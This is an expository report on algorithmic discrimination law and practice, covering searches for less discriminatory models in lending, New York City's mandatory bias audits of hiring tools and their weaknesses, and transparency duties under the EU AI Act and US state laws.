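Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and p₁ and p₂ are the base rates, with p₁ the higher. In the earlier hiring example, 500 of 1,000 people in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B were qualified. With λ = 1, U* is 1 − (1,000/1,300) × 0.3 = 0.77. The tool selected 80% of qualified people and 11% of unqualified people, so its usefulness was 0.69. The employer therefore cannot argue that equal selection rates are mathematically impossible at that level of usefulness. But the calculation assumes that someone already knows who is qualified, so it does not show that anyone could build a model that is as useful and has equal selection rates.

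Finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but a company with full information about the population could efficiently approximate it as closely as it liked. Companies can therefore reasonably object to a requirement to find the least discriminatory model, but intractability is a poor excuse for not searching for a less discriminatory one.

Laufer and colleagues also tested a simple search that retrains a model 100 times and keeps the version with the smallest gap. On census data, this reduced the gap on new people by 4.5 points for decision trees and by up to 1 point for random forests. The random forests also became slightly more useful, while logistic regression models became less useful. The search did not reliably reduce the gap on German credit data. On the census data, the random forest it picked had the smallest gap on new people only 30–37% of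 the time. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, and it would be unreasonable to punish the company for that alone. The rejection is much more damning if the company knew at the time that the rejected model was better.

### When a company can stop

Lenders have complained that a search could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule. Suppose a company has trained t models with the same randomised procedure. With confidence 1 − α, the chance that the next model beats the best so far is at most

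1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

After a company has trained 100 models, the chance that the next one will have a smaller gap between groups than the best so far is at most 7.4%, at 95% confidence. If the best model has a gap of 8 points, the next one can reduce it by at most 8 points, so the expected gain is below 0.6 points. After 1,000 models, the expected gain is below 0.08 points. The company can stop when the expected gain no longer justifies the cost of training another model, and it can show a court the calculation.

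Hays and colleagues trained models on samples of 3,000 people from income, employment and mortgage data. Gaps between groups often varied by about 20 points from model to model, while accuracy varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each additional model improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, but lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more, which makes training more expensive and probably makes the models more similar.

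The guarantee also covers only repeated use of one procedure. A lender could retrain a model 1,000 times with postcodes as an input and prove that more retraining is pointless, without trying a model that leaves postcodes out.

### Showing that an alternative exists without building it

A rejected applicant who sues over a large model can rarely afford to train an alternative. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating a frontier, the curve of the best performance that models of a given size can achieve at each level of the gap between groups. If the company's model falls well short of the curve, the company could have reduced the gap without losing performance.

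They derive a formula for how the frontier moves as models and datasets grow. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, fits the formula to the results, and extrapolates to the size of the company's model. This requires test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the company's model and training set. The company would have to supply most of this, but could keep the model secret.

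So far Cen and colleagues have tested the formula only on synthetic data, for one measure of performance and one of fairness. It worked even when some of their assumptions failed. A judge might still hesitate to rely on the estimate, because Title VII refers to an employer that "refuses to adopt" an alternative, and an employer cannot adopt a point on a curve. The estimate may be more useful earlier in a case, to persuade a judge to order the company to hand over more data.

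### What lenders do in practice

American lenders have been checking their models for discrimination for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how this works. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team. Lenders typically rank models by risk and review their inputs to remove protected characteristics and obvious proxies, often using green, yellow and red lists. They also test models that approve or price loans for gaps between groups, mostly by race and sex.

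If the test shows a gap, many teams look for an alternative. Most remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A former regulator said that this "tends to be as far as companies go", and several engineers consider this method useless for complex models, in which other inputs can make up for the missing one. A few lenders build thousands of candidates and choose the fairest among those whose performance is within 1–2% of the original's. One lawyer said that their bank often skips the test if a model uses ordinary credit data.

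Lawyers largely decide who can see which information, and at many lenders the people who build models may not see data on race or sex, or even the test results. One engineer described modellers who were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, because its lawyers fear that 150 runs would amount to using the demographic data indirectly.

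The fair lending team can only advise, and executives may keep the original model and accept the legal risk. Some lenders tolerate no loss of performance. One specialist pointed out that lenders may let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, yet reject a fairer model over a smaller loss. It is hard to see what business need explains that difference.

Supervision was the main reason this work continued. Federal examiners visit lenders routinely, whereas the agency that handles job discrimination mostly waits for complaints. Interviewees worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits, and one lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". But examiners gave little guidance on methods or acceptable losses, so some lenders experimented while others concentrated on paperwork. A typical memo lists the model's inputs, its test results, any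 alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. An engineer who had also been a regulator thought many lenders wanted only "a credible performance" of searching. The study includes no small lenders, and interviewees may have described their employers generously, so typical practice could well be weaker.

### Is the search itself discriminatory?

The lawyers are cautious because of a serious objection. A lender that replaces Model A with Model B because B approves more women has made a decision on the basis of sex. Twenty fewer men get loans, and some of them could say they were denied because they are men.

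Black and colleagues answered this in 2024 by distinguishing the choice of a model from decisions about individuals. Model B does not use sex as an input, so a man and a woman with the same record get the same result. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions concerned individual applicants whose race could determine whether they were admitted. The ruling also applied the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which does not directly bind private companies.

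The 2009 ruling against New Haven is a harder precedent, because the city had also acted on group results when it threw out its promotion exam. But the firefighters had already taken that exam, and the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A lender that compares models before launch is in a similar position to that employer, while one that withdraws a model after seeing whom it approved is closer to New Haven.

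Fair lending law forbids the lender to put race or sex into the model, even to correct an error. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) found that one online lender's loans to Black borrowers and to men were less profitable than its other loans. Adding race and gender to the model would have corrected the errors in its risk estimates that caused this. Choosing among finished models by their group totals is legally much safer, and some lenders' lawyers have approved it.

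Methods that use group data during training fall between these. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* promotes one in which a second model is trained to predict each applicant's group from the first model's output, and the first model is penalised when the predictions are correct. An engineer in the 2026 interviews found a related method far more effective than removing inputs, but many lenders avoid such methods as too risky. The distinction between these methods and a search among candidate models is not entirely convincing, since picking the model with the smallest gap from thousands of candidates also optimises for group results. Still, the strongest part of the reply is that in both cases the finished model can treat two people with the same record alike.

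### The incentive after the change to Regulation B

The main reason lenders gave for searching for less discriminatory models was the prospect of an examination. The CFPB's 2026 rule weakens that reason by removing disparate impact from Regulation B. Judges may reject the rule, since Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the statute as covering disparate impact. But that would not oblige examiners to look for disparate impact. Even before the rule, the CFPB had announced that it would not pursue bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence.

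Housing law and state law still give some lenders a reason to search. But a company that offers only car loans or credit cards, in a state without a strong law, now has little legal incentive to do so. One lawyer said that testing without a legal mandate can even create risk, presumably because the results could become evidence. The rule may add to that risk. It prohibits proxies intended either to advantage or to disadvantage people, so an opponent could try to use it against a lender that chose its inputs to help one group.

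A future administration could restore the old rule, and claimants have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But the Act protects lenders that followed a CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that stops searching for less discriminatory models now can therefore expect some protection for the loans it refuses in the meantime.

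## New York City's mandatory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial decision tools. In a bias audit, an outsider tests how a tool's outputs differ between groups. Employers must publish the results, whereas American lenders show the results of their fairness tests only to examiners, if to anyone. Researchers have since collected and closely checked the published audits, so there is unusually good evidence of what happened when the city turned a fairness duty into a formula.

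### From the council's aim to a table of ratios

The city council passed the law in 2021 to combat discrimination in hiring, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). The law bars an employer from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law doesn't ban discriminatory tools. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), publishing the results is meant to help applicants make informed choices about where to apply, which would give employers and vendors a reason to use fairer models.

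The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had to decide what an auditor should measure. Its then commissioner later told the council that the bias audit had been an "undefined concept" at the time (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). After two rounds of public comment and two delays, the department settled on the impact ratio. If a tool picks applicants, the auditor calculates the ratio from the share of each group that the tool selects. If a tool scores them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The audit covers sex, race and combinations of the two, but not age, disability or pregnancy.

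The council wanted to reduce discrimination, but the rule sets no minimum ratio for a tool to meet. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, and keep using the tool. The department enforces only the duties to audit, publish and notify. A separate agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's discrimination law.

The law also takes its categories from the federal workforce reports that the EEOC has proposed to end. If the EEOC ends them, the city's rule will refer to categories that no federal form requires, and the department will probably have to write its own.

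### Who decides whether a tool counts

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. On an ordinary reading, that includes any score a recruiter takes seriously. The department's rule is much narrower. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's judgement. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

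Suppose a recruiter weights a tool's score at 40%, the CV at 40% and references at 20%. The rule doesn't cover the tool, because the score doesn't outweigh the CV. If the recruiter moves five points from the CV to the score, the employer needs an audit. The software is the same in both cases, and an applicant can't see the weights.

Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can therefore use identical models and have different duties. The researchers knew of no vendor whose tool fully replaces human judgement in hiring, so in practice the law's reach depends on what "substantially assist" means. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets that description. It doesn't have to disclose its decision, and the law offers no formal way to challenge it. The vendor, which knows the most about the tool, has no duties under the law.

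### Searching 391 employers

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look, or completed an audit and withheld it to avoid legal trouble. Some of these explanations are lawful and others aren't, and nobody outside the company can tell which applies. The public can therefore count only the employers that comply, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

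The law also gives employers a reason not to publish their audit results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination suit can cost far more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. No federal agency has promised leniency to employers that publish bad results.

In the 13 distinct audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. These early results probably looked so good partly because employers with poor results had the strongest reason to withhold them or to decide that their tool wasn't covered. The 96% figure is therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

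### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work at the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, though it sounds much worse, because a complete audit covers 23 groups (two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and their 14 combinations). If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with only 17 ratios would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one that did. Some of the low ratios are therefore likely to be noise from small groups.

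All of the low ratios involved race, or race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The researchers saw no clear pattern in the rest.

Auditors even disagreed about how to calculate the ratio. The ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors had different ideas about which groups could serve as the comparison. The rule also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so many audits give no ratio for Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants.

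Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", sometimes without knowing the sex or race of the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything.

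### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

83% of the audits lacked data on some applicants' sex or race, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. An auditor must state how many people it left out, but doesn't have to consider how including them could change the result.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and the auditor doesn't know which group another *x* applicants belong to. The group's true selection rate must then lie within these bounds:

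s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

For both bounds, the researchers assume that all the unknown applicants belong to this group. The lower bound is the group's selection rate if the tool rejected all of them, and the upper bound is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each bound by the selection rate of the most selected group, which the researchers hold fixed, gives a range for the impact ratio.

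For example, suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so the published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 450 of 1,200 women, or 37.5%, and the ratio is 0.75. If they were all women and the tool selected them all, the ratio is 1.08.

Where an audit disclosed the number of unknown applicants, Gerchick and colleagues computed this range for its ratios. For 70% of the ratios, the lower end was below 0.8. The lower end assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants divide between groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, 100 of the 200 would then be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be 450/1,100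 divided by 50%, or 0.82. On this assumption, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers preferred the first assumption partly because earlier work suggests that people whose data are missing differ from everyone else.

Neither percentage estimates how many tools have a gap. They measure how often a reader of the audit can't rule one out.

Auditors could narrow the range with almost no extra work, since they know whether the tool selected the applicants whose sex is unknown. If it selected 80 of the 200, at most 120 rejected women can be missing from the count. With the men's rate still fixed, the lowest possible ratio then rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report these figures, which the law doesn't currently require.

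### Whose applicants the audit describes

The research institute Data & Society wrote its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* while the department was still drafting its rule. It described the law as making employers account for how their systems treat "the actual population of job seekers". The final rule doesn't guarantee that, because an auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, or use test data if there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit.

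Of the reports, 75% used real data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data were worthless. Gerchick and colleagues found audits whose applicant scores came from a random number generator, which would produce roughly equal results for every group whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for each group.

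Pooling data across employers is harder to criticise, because a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful test. But it can hide an employer that uses the tool badly. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them select 50 men and 50 women, and the tenth sets a different cut-off and selects 50 men and 20 women. The tenth employer's own ratio is 0.4, but the pooled ratio is 47% divided by 50%, or 0.94, and all ten can post it.

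Readers often can't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contains. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports that different companies had posted, which they call "silent duplicates". Reports on tools from HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, seemed to share underlying results across JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI Consulting Group conducted all the audits with duplicates. Lawful pooling of data from several employers could explain the duplicates, but the reports didn't give enough information to confirm it.

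### Above the median, below the cut-off

For tools that score applicants, the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The median is a poor cutoff because an employer with hundreds of applicants for one job will usually interview far fewer than half of them.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply, and the employer interviews only the top 5%, which is 100 people.

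| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 520 (52%) | 480 (48%) | 0.92 |
| Score in the top 5% | 70 (7%) | 30 (3%) | 0.43 |

The employer publishes 0.92, although people from A are more than twice as likely to get an interview. This can happen whenever two groups have similar scores in the middle but one has more people at the top. The error can also make a tool look worse than it is in use. The median is also a fairly lenient cutoff. With two equally large groups, the ratio drops below 0.8 only if more than about 56% of one group and less than about 44% of the other score above the median.

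The vendor in the earlier hiring example got a good ratio by testing at a cut-off the employer didn't use. An honest auditor who follows New York's rule may do the same, because the rule uses the median score as the cut-off. The median suits vendors with many customers, who need a test that doesn't depend on each customer's cut-off. But each employer knows its own cut-off and could count the people above it. Gerchick and colleagues want audits to report gaps across the whole range of scores and to reflect how employers use the tool.

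### Two complaints in two years

In June 2025, two years after the law took effect, Mayuga told the council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that it had received no new resources for the job and not many complaints. It would continue with an "education-first approach".

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work that December. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, when the department received two complaints about hiring tools, according to the news site Hoodline (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems, according to the compliance blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The auditors also made 12 test calls and urged the city to route complaints better. They judged enforcement "ineffective",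 as quoted in the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The small number of complaints offers little reassurance, because applicants who never learn that a tool screened them have no reason to complain. The employers that tell applicants nothing are also the ones the department most needs to hear about. According to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

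The state's auditors could only call their 17 cases "potential" noncompliance. Null compliance probably limits public auditors as well as students, unless the auditors can see how much weight an employer gives to a score.

### More staff in 2026, but the same rule

The city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city also has a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department is now authorized to employ 561 people, more than ever, but only 409 posts were filled when Levine (2026) addressed the council in May, in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*. He listed cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, employment agencies and a used-car dealer, but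 none about hiring tools.

That may change. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, says algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. But Wright and colleagues had read Local Law 144 as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, so an employer might contest a subpoena for its hiring records. Without those records, the department would struggle to prove that a recruiter gave a score more weight than anything else.

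The rule has not changed. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect the city's own employees and keeps the existing definition of a covered tool. Hoodline reported in May that a separate bill would create an office to run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement actions. Neither measure would add a pass mark or replace the median.

### What the law achieved, and how to repair it

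Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found published results from only five companies. Just over a year later there were 116 audits. They are flawed, but they contain figures that outsiders almost never had before and that federal regulators would normally have needed a discrimination complaint to obtain. The law also created a market for auditors and a place to try out methods. It is much less clear whether the law has helped any applicant. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether it has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to monitor.

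Gerchick and colleagues propose ten fixes. Several would make audits easier to find and compare. The city would keep a public register, and employers would post audits at a standard address, in a machine-readable format, without deleting old ones. Some employers or auditors had overwritten the previous year's audit with the new one, and only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a visible successor in 2024.

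Other proposals would give auditors better access to the tools and have them cover more characteristics, such as age and disability, and calculate bounds for missing data. Auditors would need published criteria before declaring that a tool had passed. Employers would have to register an audit before using the tool, and disclose who reviewed the results and what they do in response. The department would have to penalise employers that don't comply.

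Most of these changes would cost little, and reporting the ratio at the employer's real cut-off would probably improve the audits most. But a register lists only employers that admit they are covered, and the researchers' ten proposals don't address the definition of a covered tool. The city could require any employer that uses a scoring tool without an audit to file a short statement of why the rule doesn't apply, which an inspector could then check. It could also adopt the presumption of influence from Colorado's October draft, which would require employers who say their recruiters only glance at the score to produce evidence of that.

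## What transparency duties disclose, and to whom

Under New York's audit law, employers publish their ratios, and applicants are supposed to draw conclusions from them. Most transparency duties have narrower audiences. An affected person gets a notice that an organisation uses a system, a deployer gets the vendor's instructions, a regulator can ask for the technical file, and the public gets a register entry or a summary.

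### One hiring tool, four truthful documents

Suppose the vendor of the hiring model that gave the applicant 58 points sells it in Europe after the AI Act's high-risk duties start. It and the employer produce these documents:

| Recipient | Document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Notice | "We use an AI system to help select candidates for interview." |
| Employer | Instructions for use | The tool's purpose, its measured accuracy, a warning that it works poorly for career changers, and advice that higher scores mean better candidates |
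| Regulator | Technical file | The full formula, including the point it subtracts for each month out of work, the training data and the test results |
| Public | Register entry | The vendor's name, the tool's purpose, a line about "work history and test results", and a copy of the instructions |

All four disclosures are accurate. The applicant learns that a model was involved, but not that her career gap kept her from getting an interview. The employer knows her score but may not know what lowered it. Only the technical file records the penalty for gaps, and the vendor keeps that file to itself until an authority asks for it.

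The affected person could look up the tool in the register, but her notice doesn't name it. She has a separate right to demand an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, and the employer will then have to find out the reasons. A strict regulator might object that the tool's instructions contain too little detail to count as "sufficiently transparent" under Article 13.

### Telling people that a system is in use

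Article 26 of the AI Act requires the notice to the applicant. This duty covers high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people, and starts in December 2027 for hiring tools.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers different situations. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Deployers must tell people when they use a system to read their emotions or sort them by biometric features, and must label deepfakes. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must add a machine-readable mark showing that the output is artificial. The European Union gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add these marks.

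An applicant who types her details into a chatbot on a careers page must be able to tell that it is a chatbot. Until December 2027, the AI Act doesn't require the employer to tell her that a model then ranks her application. The GDPR already requires a notice if the model decides alone, but employers usually deny that it does.

### What vendors must tell deployers

Under Article 13, a vendor's instructions must state the tool's purpose, its level of accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, the input data it needs, and the measures for human oversight. The vendor writes the description of the purpose, but under the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the intended purpose also depends on sales materials and promotional statements. A vendor that advertises a tool for screening CVs therefore can't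 easily exclude recruitment from its intended purpose by writing "not for recruitment" in the manual.

Many hiring tools contain a model made by another company. If a company turns another firm's system into a high-risk one, it takes over the vendor's duties, often without knowing how the original system works. In July 2026 the European Union spelled out that the original vendor must then provide technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It can now be fined for failing to do so. But the vendor doesn't have to provide any of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A single line in the terms of use could be enough to exempt it, and the company that adapted the system would still have to document a model it can't inspect.

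Colorado regulates the same chain. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules would require vendors to list the types of decision a tool is and isn't meant for, and to describe the training data in enough detail to show whether they include sensitive or biometric data. A "midstream developer", a company that builds someone else's decision tool into its own product, would have to reasonably obtain the original developer's documents and pass them on to its customers. The draft's example is an application built on a third party's language model. In that case, the company would have to obtain the documents only "to the extent possible", so its customers would receive no documentation of the model if the model's maker never wrote any.

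A Colorado vendor may withhold trade secrets, but under the draft it must cite the legal authority for doing so and still supply enough information to meet the statute's requirements without revealing the secret. The rule is sensible in principle, because secrecy then changes only the form of the disclosure. But nobody checks the vendor's trade secret claim unless the attorney general investigates. The affected person bears the consequences, because the deployer has to tell her the tool's version, its developer and the sources of her data only to the extent that the vendor has supplied that information.

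### Files for regulators and entries for the public

Article 11 requires the vendor to write a technical file before it sells a high-risk system. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, which include design choices, training data, test results and the risk-management process. This file is the most detailed of the documents and has the fewest readers. The European Union now allows small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones, to use a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. The Commission still has to design that form, so it is too early to tell how much detail it will leave out.

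Vendors must register high-risk systems from the Annex III list in a public EU database, and public bodies must also register their use of them. Private employers do not have to register their use, so the database will show that a hiring tool exists but not which companies use it to reject applicants. The Commission has a trial version online. Because private deployers do not register, the database cannot give the "comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" promised on its welcome page, the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*. Some security-related entries will be visible only to authorities.

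Vendors that judge their Annex III systems exempt from the high-risk duties must register them too. The July amendments removed from these entries the summary of why the vendor considers the system exempt and the list of countries where it is on sale. The entries will still show which exemption the vendor claims, but only an authority can now ask for the reasoning, which was the only part an outsider could have disputed.

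It isn't clear whether anyone has to register yet. The amendments postponed the high-risk requirements but did not change the registration article, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records the duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. The database seems to have been delayed until the second half of 2027, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, so vendors may have no way to register until then.

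### Summaries of training data

The AI Act also covers general-purpose models, such as the language models inside many hiring tools. Their makers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train the models. The Commission's 2025 template requires them to name large public datasets and list the most heavily used web domains, generally the top 10% by volume of content. This mainly helps copyright holders, who can check whether a model's maker copied their sites.

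California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train any generative AI system that Californians can use. The summary must address twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), including where the datasets came from, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information.

xAI, which later sued over Colorado's 2024 act as well, challenged AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", in a complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect speech, property and due process. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI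 had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). The judge did not rule that the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed. California's defence, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), is that the law makes companies give consumers facts that help them choose between products. American courts usually let states require that kind of commercial speech. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by an advocacy group that supports the law, reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply and that it expected a ruling later in the year.

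The trade-secret argument is much stronger for some topics than for others. A list of carefully chosen datasets could help a competitor, but it is hard to see how knowing that the data include personal information would. The term "high-level" also protects developers, perhaps too much, because a phrase like "publicly available web pages" may satisfy the law while giving readers almost no information.

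A summary of the billions of web pages used to train a model can't show a rejected job applicant why the model marked down her CV. Frontier-developer laws, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, are even less relevant to her, because they require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

### Lists of what governments use

People can't avoid public bodies' decisions by going elsewhere, so several governments publish lists of the algorithmic tools they use. Britain has required central departments to publish algorithmic transparency records since 2024. Each record explains what a tool does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. According to a parliamentary committee, the whole government had published only 33 records by January 2025, though more have appeared since. American federal agencies listed over 1,700 uses of AI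 in 2024, but they counted much more broadly, including tools that affect no one outside the office. Neither total can be used to work out what share of the tools in use is listed.

New York City shows why that share is hard to find out. Local Law 35 requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, and the city says the March 2026 list was the longest so far. But in a follow-up to a 2023 audit, the state comptroller found that the city "still does not maintain a complete inventory" of its AI tools, as quoted in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Agencies decide for themselves what to report, and some risk assessments are voluntary. The city also has no formal process for the public to raise concerns about a tool. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to provide one. The office was due by June, but by late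 summer the city had announced little beyond a budget for six posts.

A longer list can mean that agencies use more AI or that they report it more honestly. To tell the difference, someone would have to check the list against a source the agencies don't compile for this purpose, such as procurement records.

### How much companies disclose

The most systematic measure of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 the model itself; and 36 its distribution and use. The companies could see their scores and respond.

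The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest ever, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects that use has.

The fall in the average score overstates the decline in transparency. The 2025 index uses rewritten indicators, several of them harder to meet, and includes four added companies, all with low scores. Without those companies, the average would have been about 49. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

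The index also gives one point each for publishing an organisation chart and a risk evaluation, so a high score doesn't mean that a company has disclosed what matters most to a particular reader. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations, found that more information than ever is public about how people use foundation models, but that the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

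Smaller developers mostly document their work in model cards, which briefly describe a model's purpose, performance and limits. Researchers at Google proposed them in 2019. On Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, 67% of models have one, and the median card is about 238 words long, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

Findings about what model cards contain vary with the cards sampled. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% of a sample of 100 described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, around 60% named unsuitable uses, and about 20% covered how to interpret the model. *Learning From the Best* (2026) looked at 18 of the most popular cards and found that 12 had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Developers describe a model's design more readily than what can go wrong with it, although a deployer choosing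 a hiring tool has more need to know what can go wrong.

A much larger study found less disclosure. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. On average, the tool could fill in only 19.5% of the fields it drew from model cards, such as datasets, limitations and ethical considerations. It found named datasets for 39% of models. The true figures are probably higher, because software can miss information written in ordinary prose.

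The same study shows how a completeness score can overstate how much a developer has documented. The tool's overall score averaged 54 out of 100, and no model scored below 46.6. Most of those points came from items such as the model's name and version, which the tool finds for every model. A developer that documented almost nothing could truthfully advertise a score of 47.

### The argument that seeing is not knowing

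In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question whether people who can see inside a system will understand it, and whether people who understand it can hold someone responsible. Filling in disclosure forms better would not resolve these doubts.

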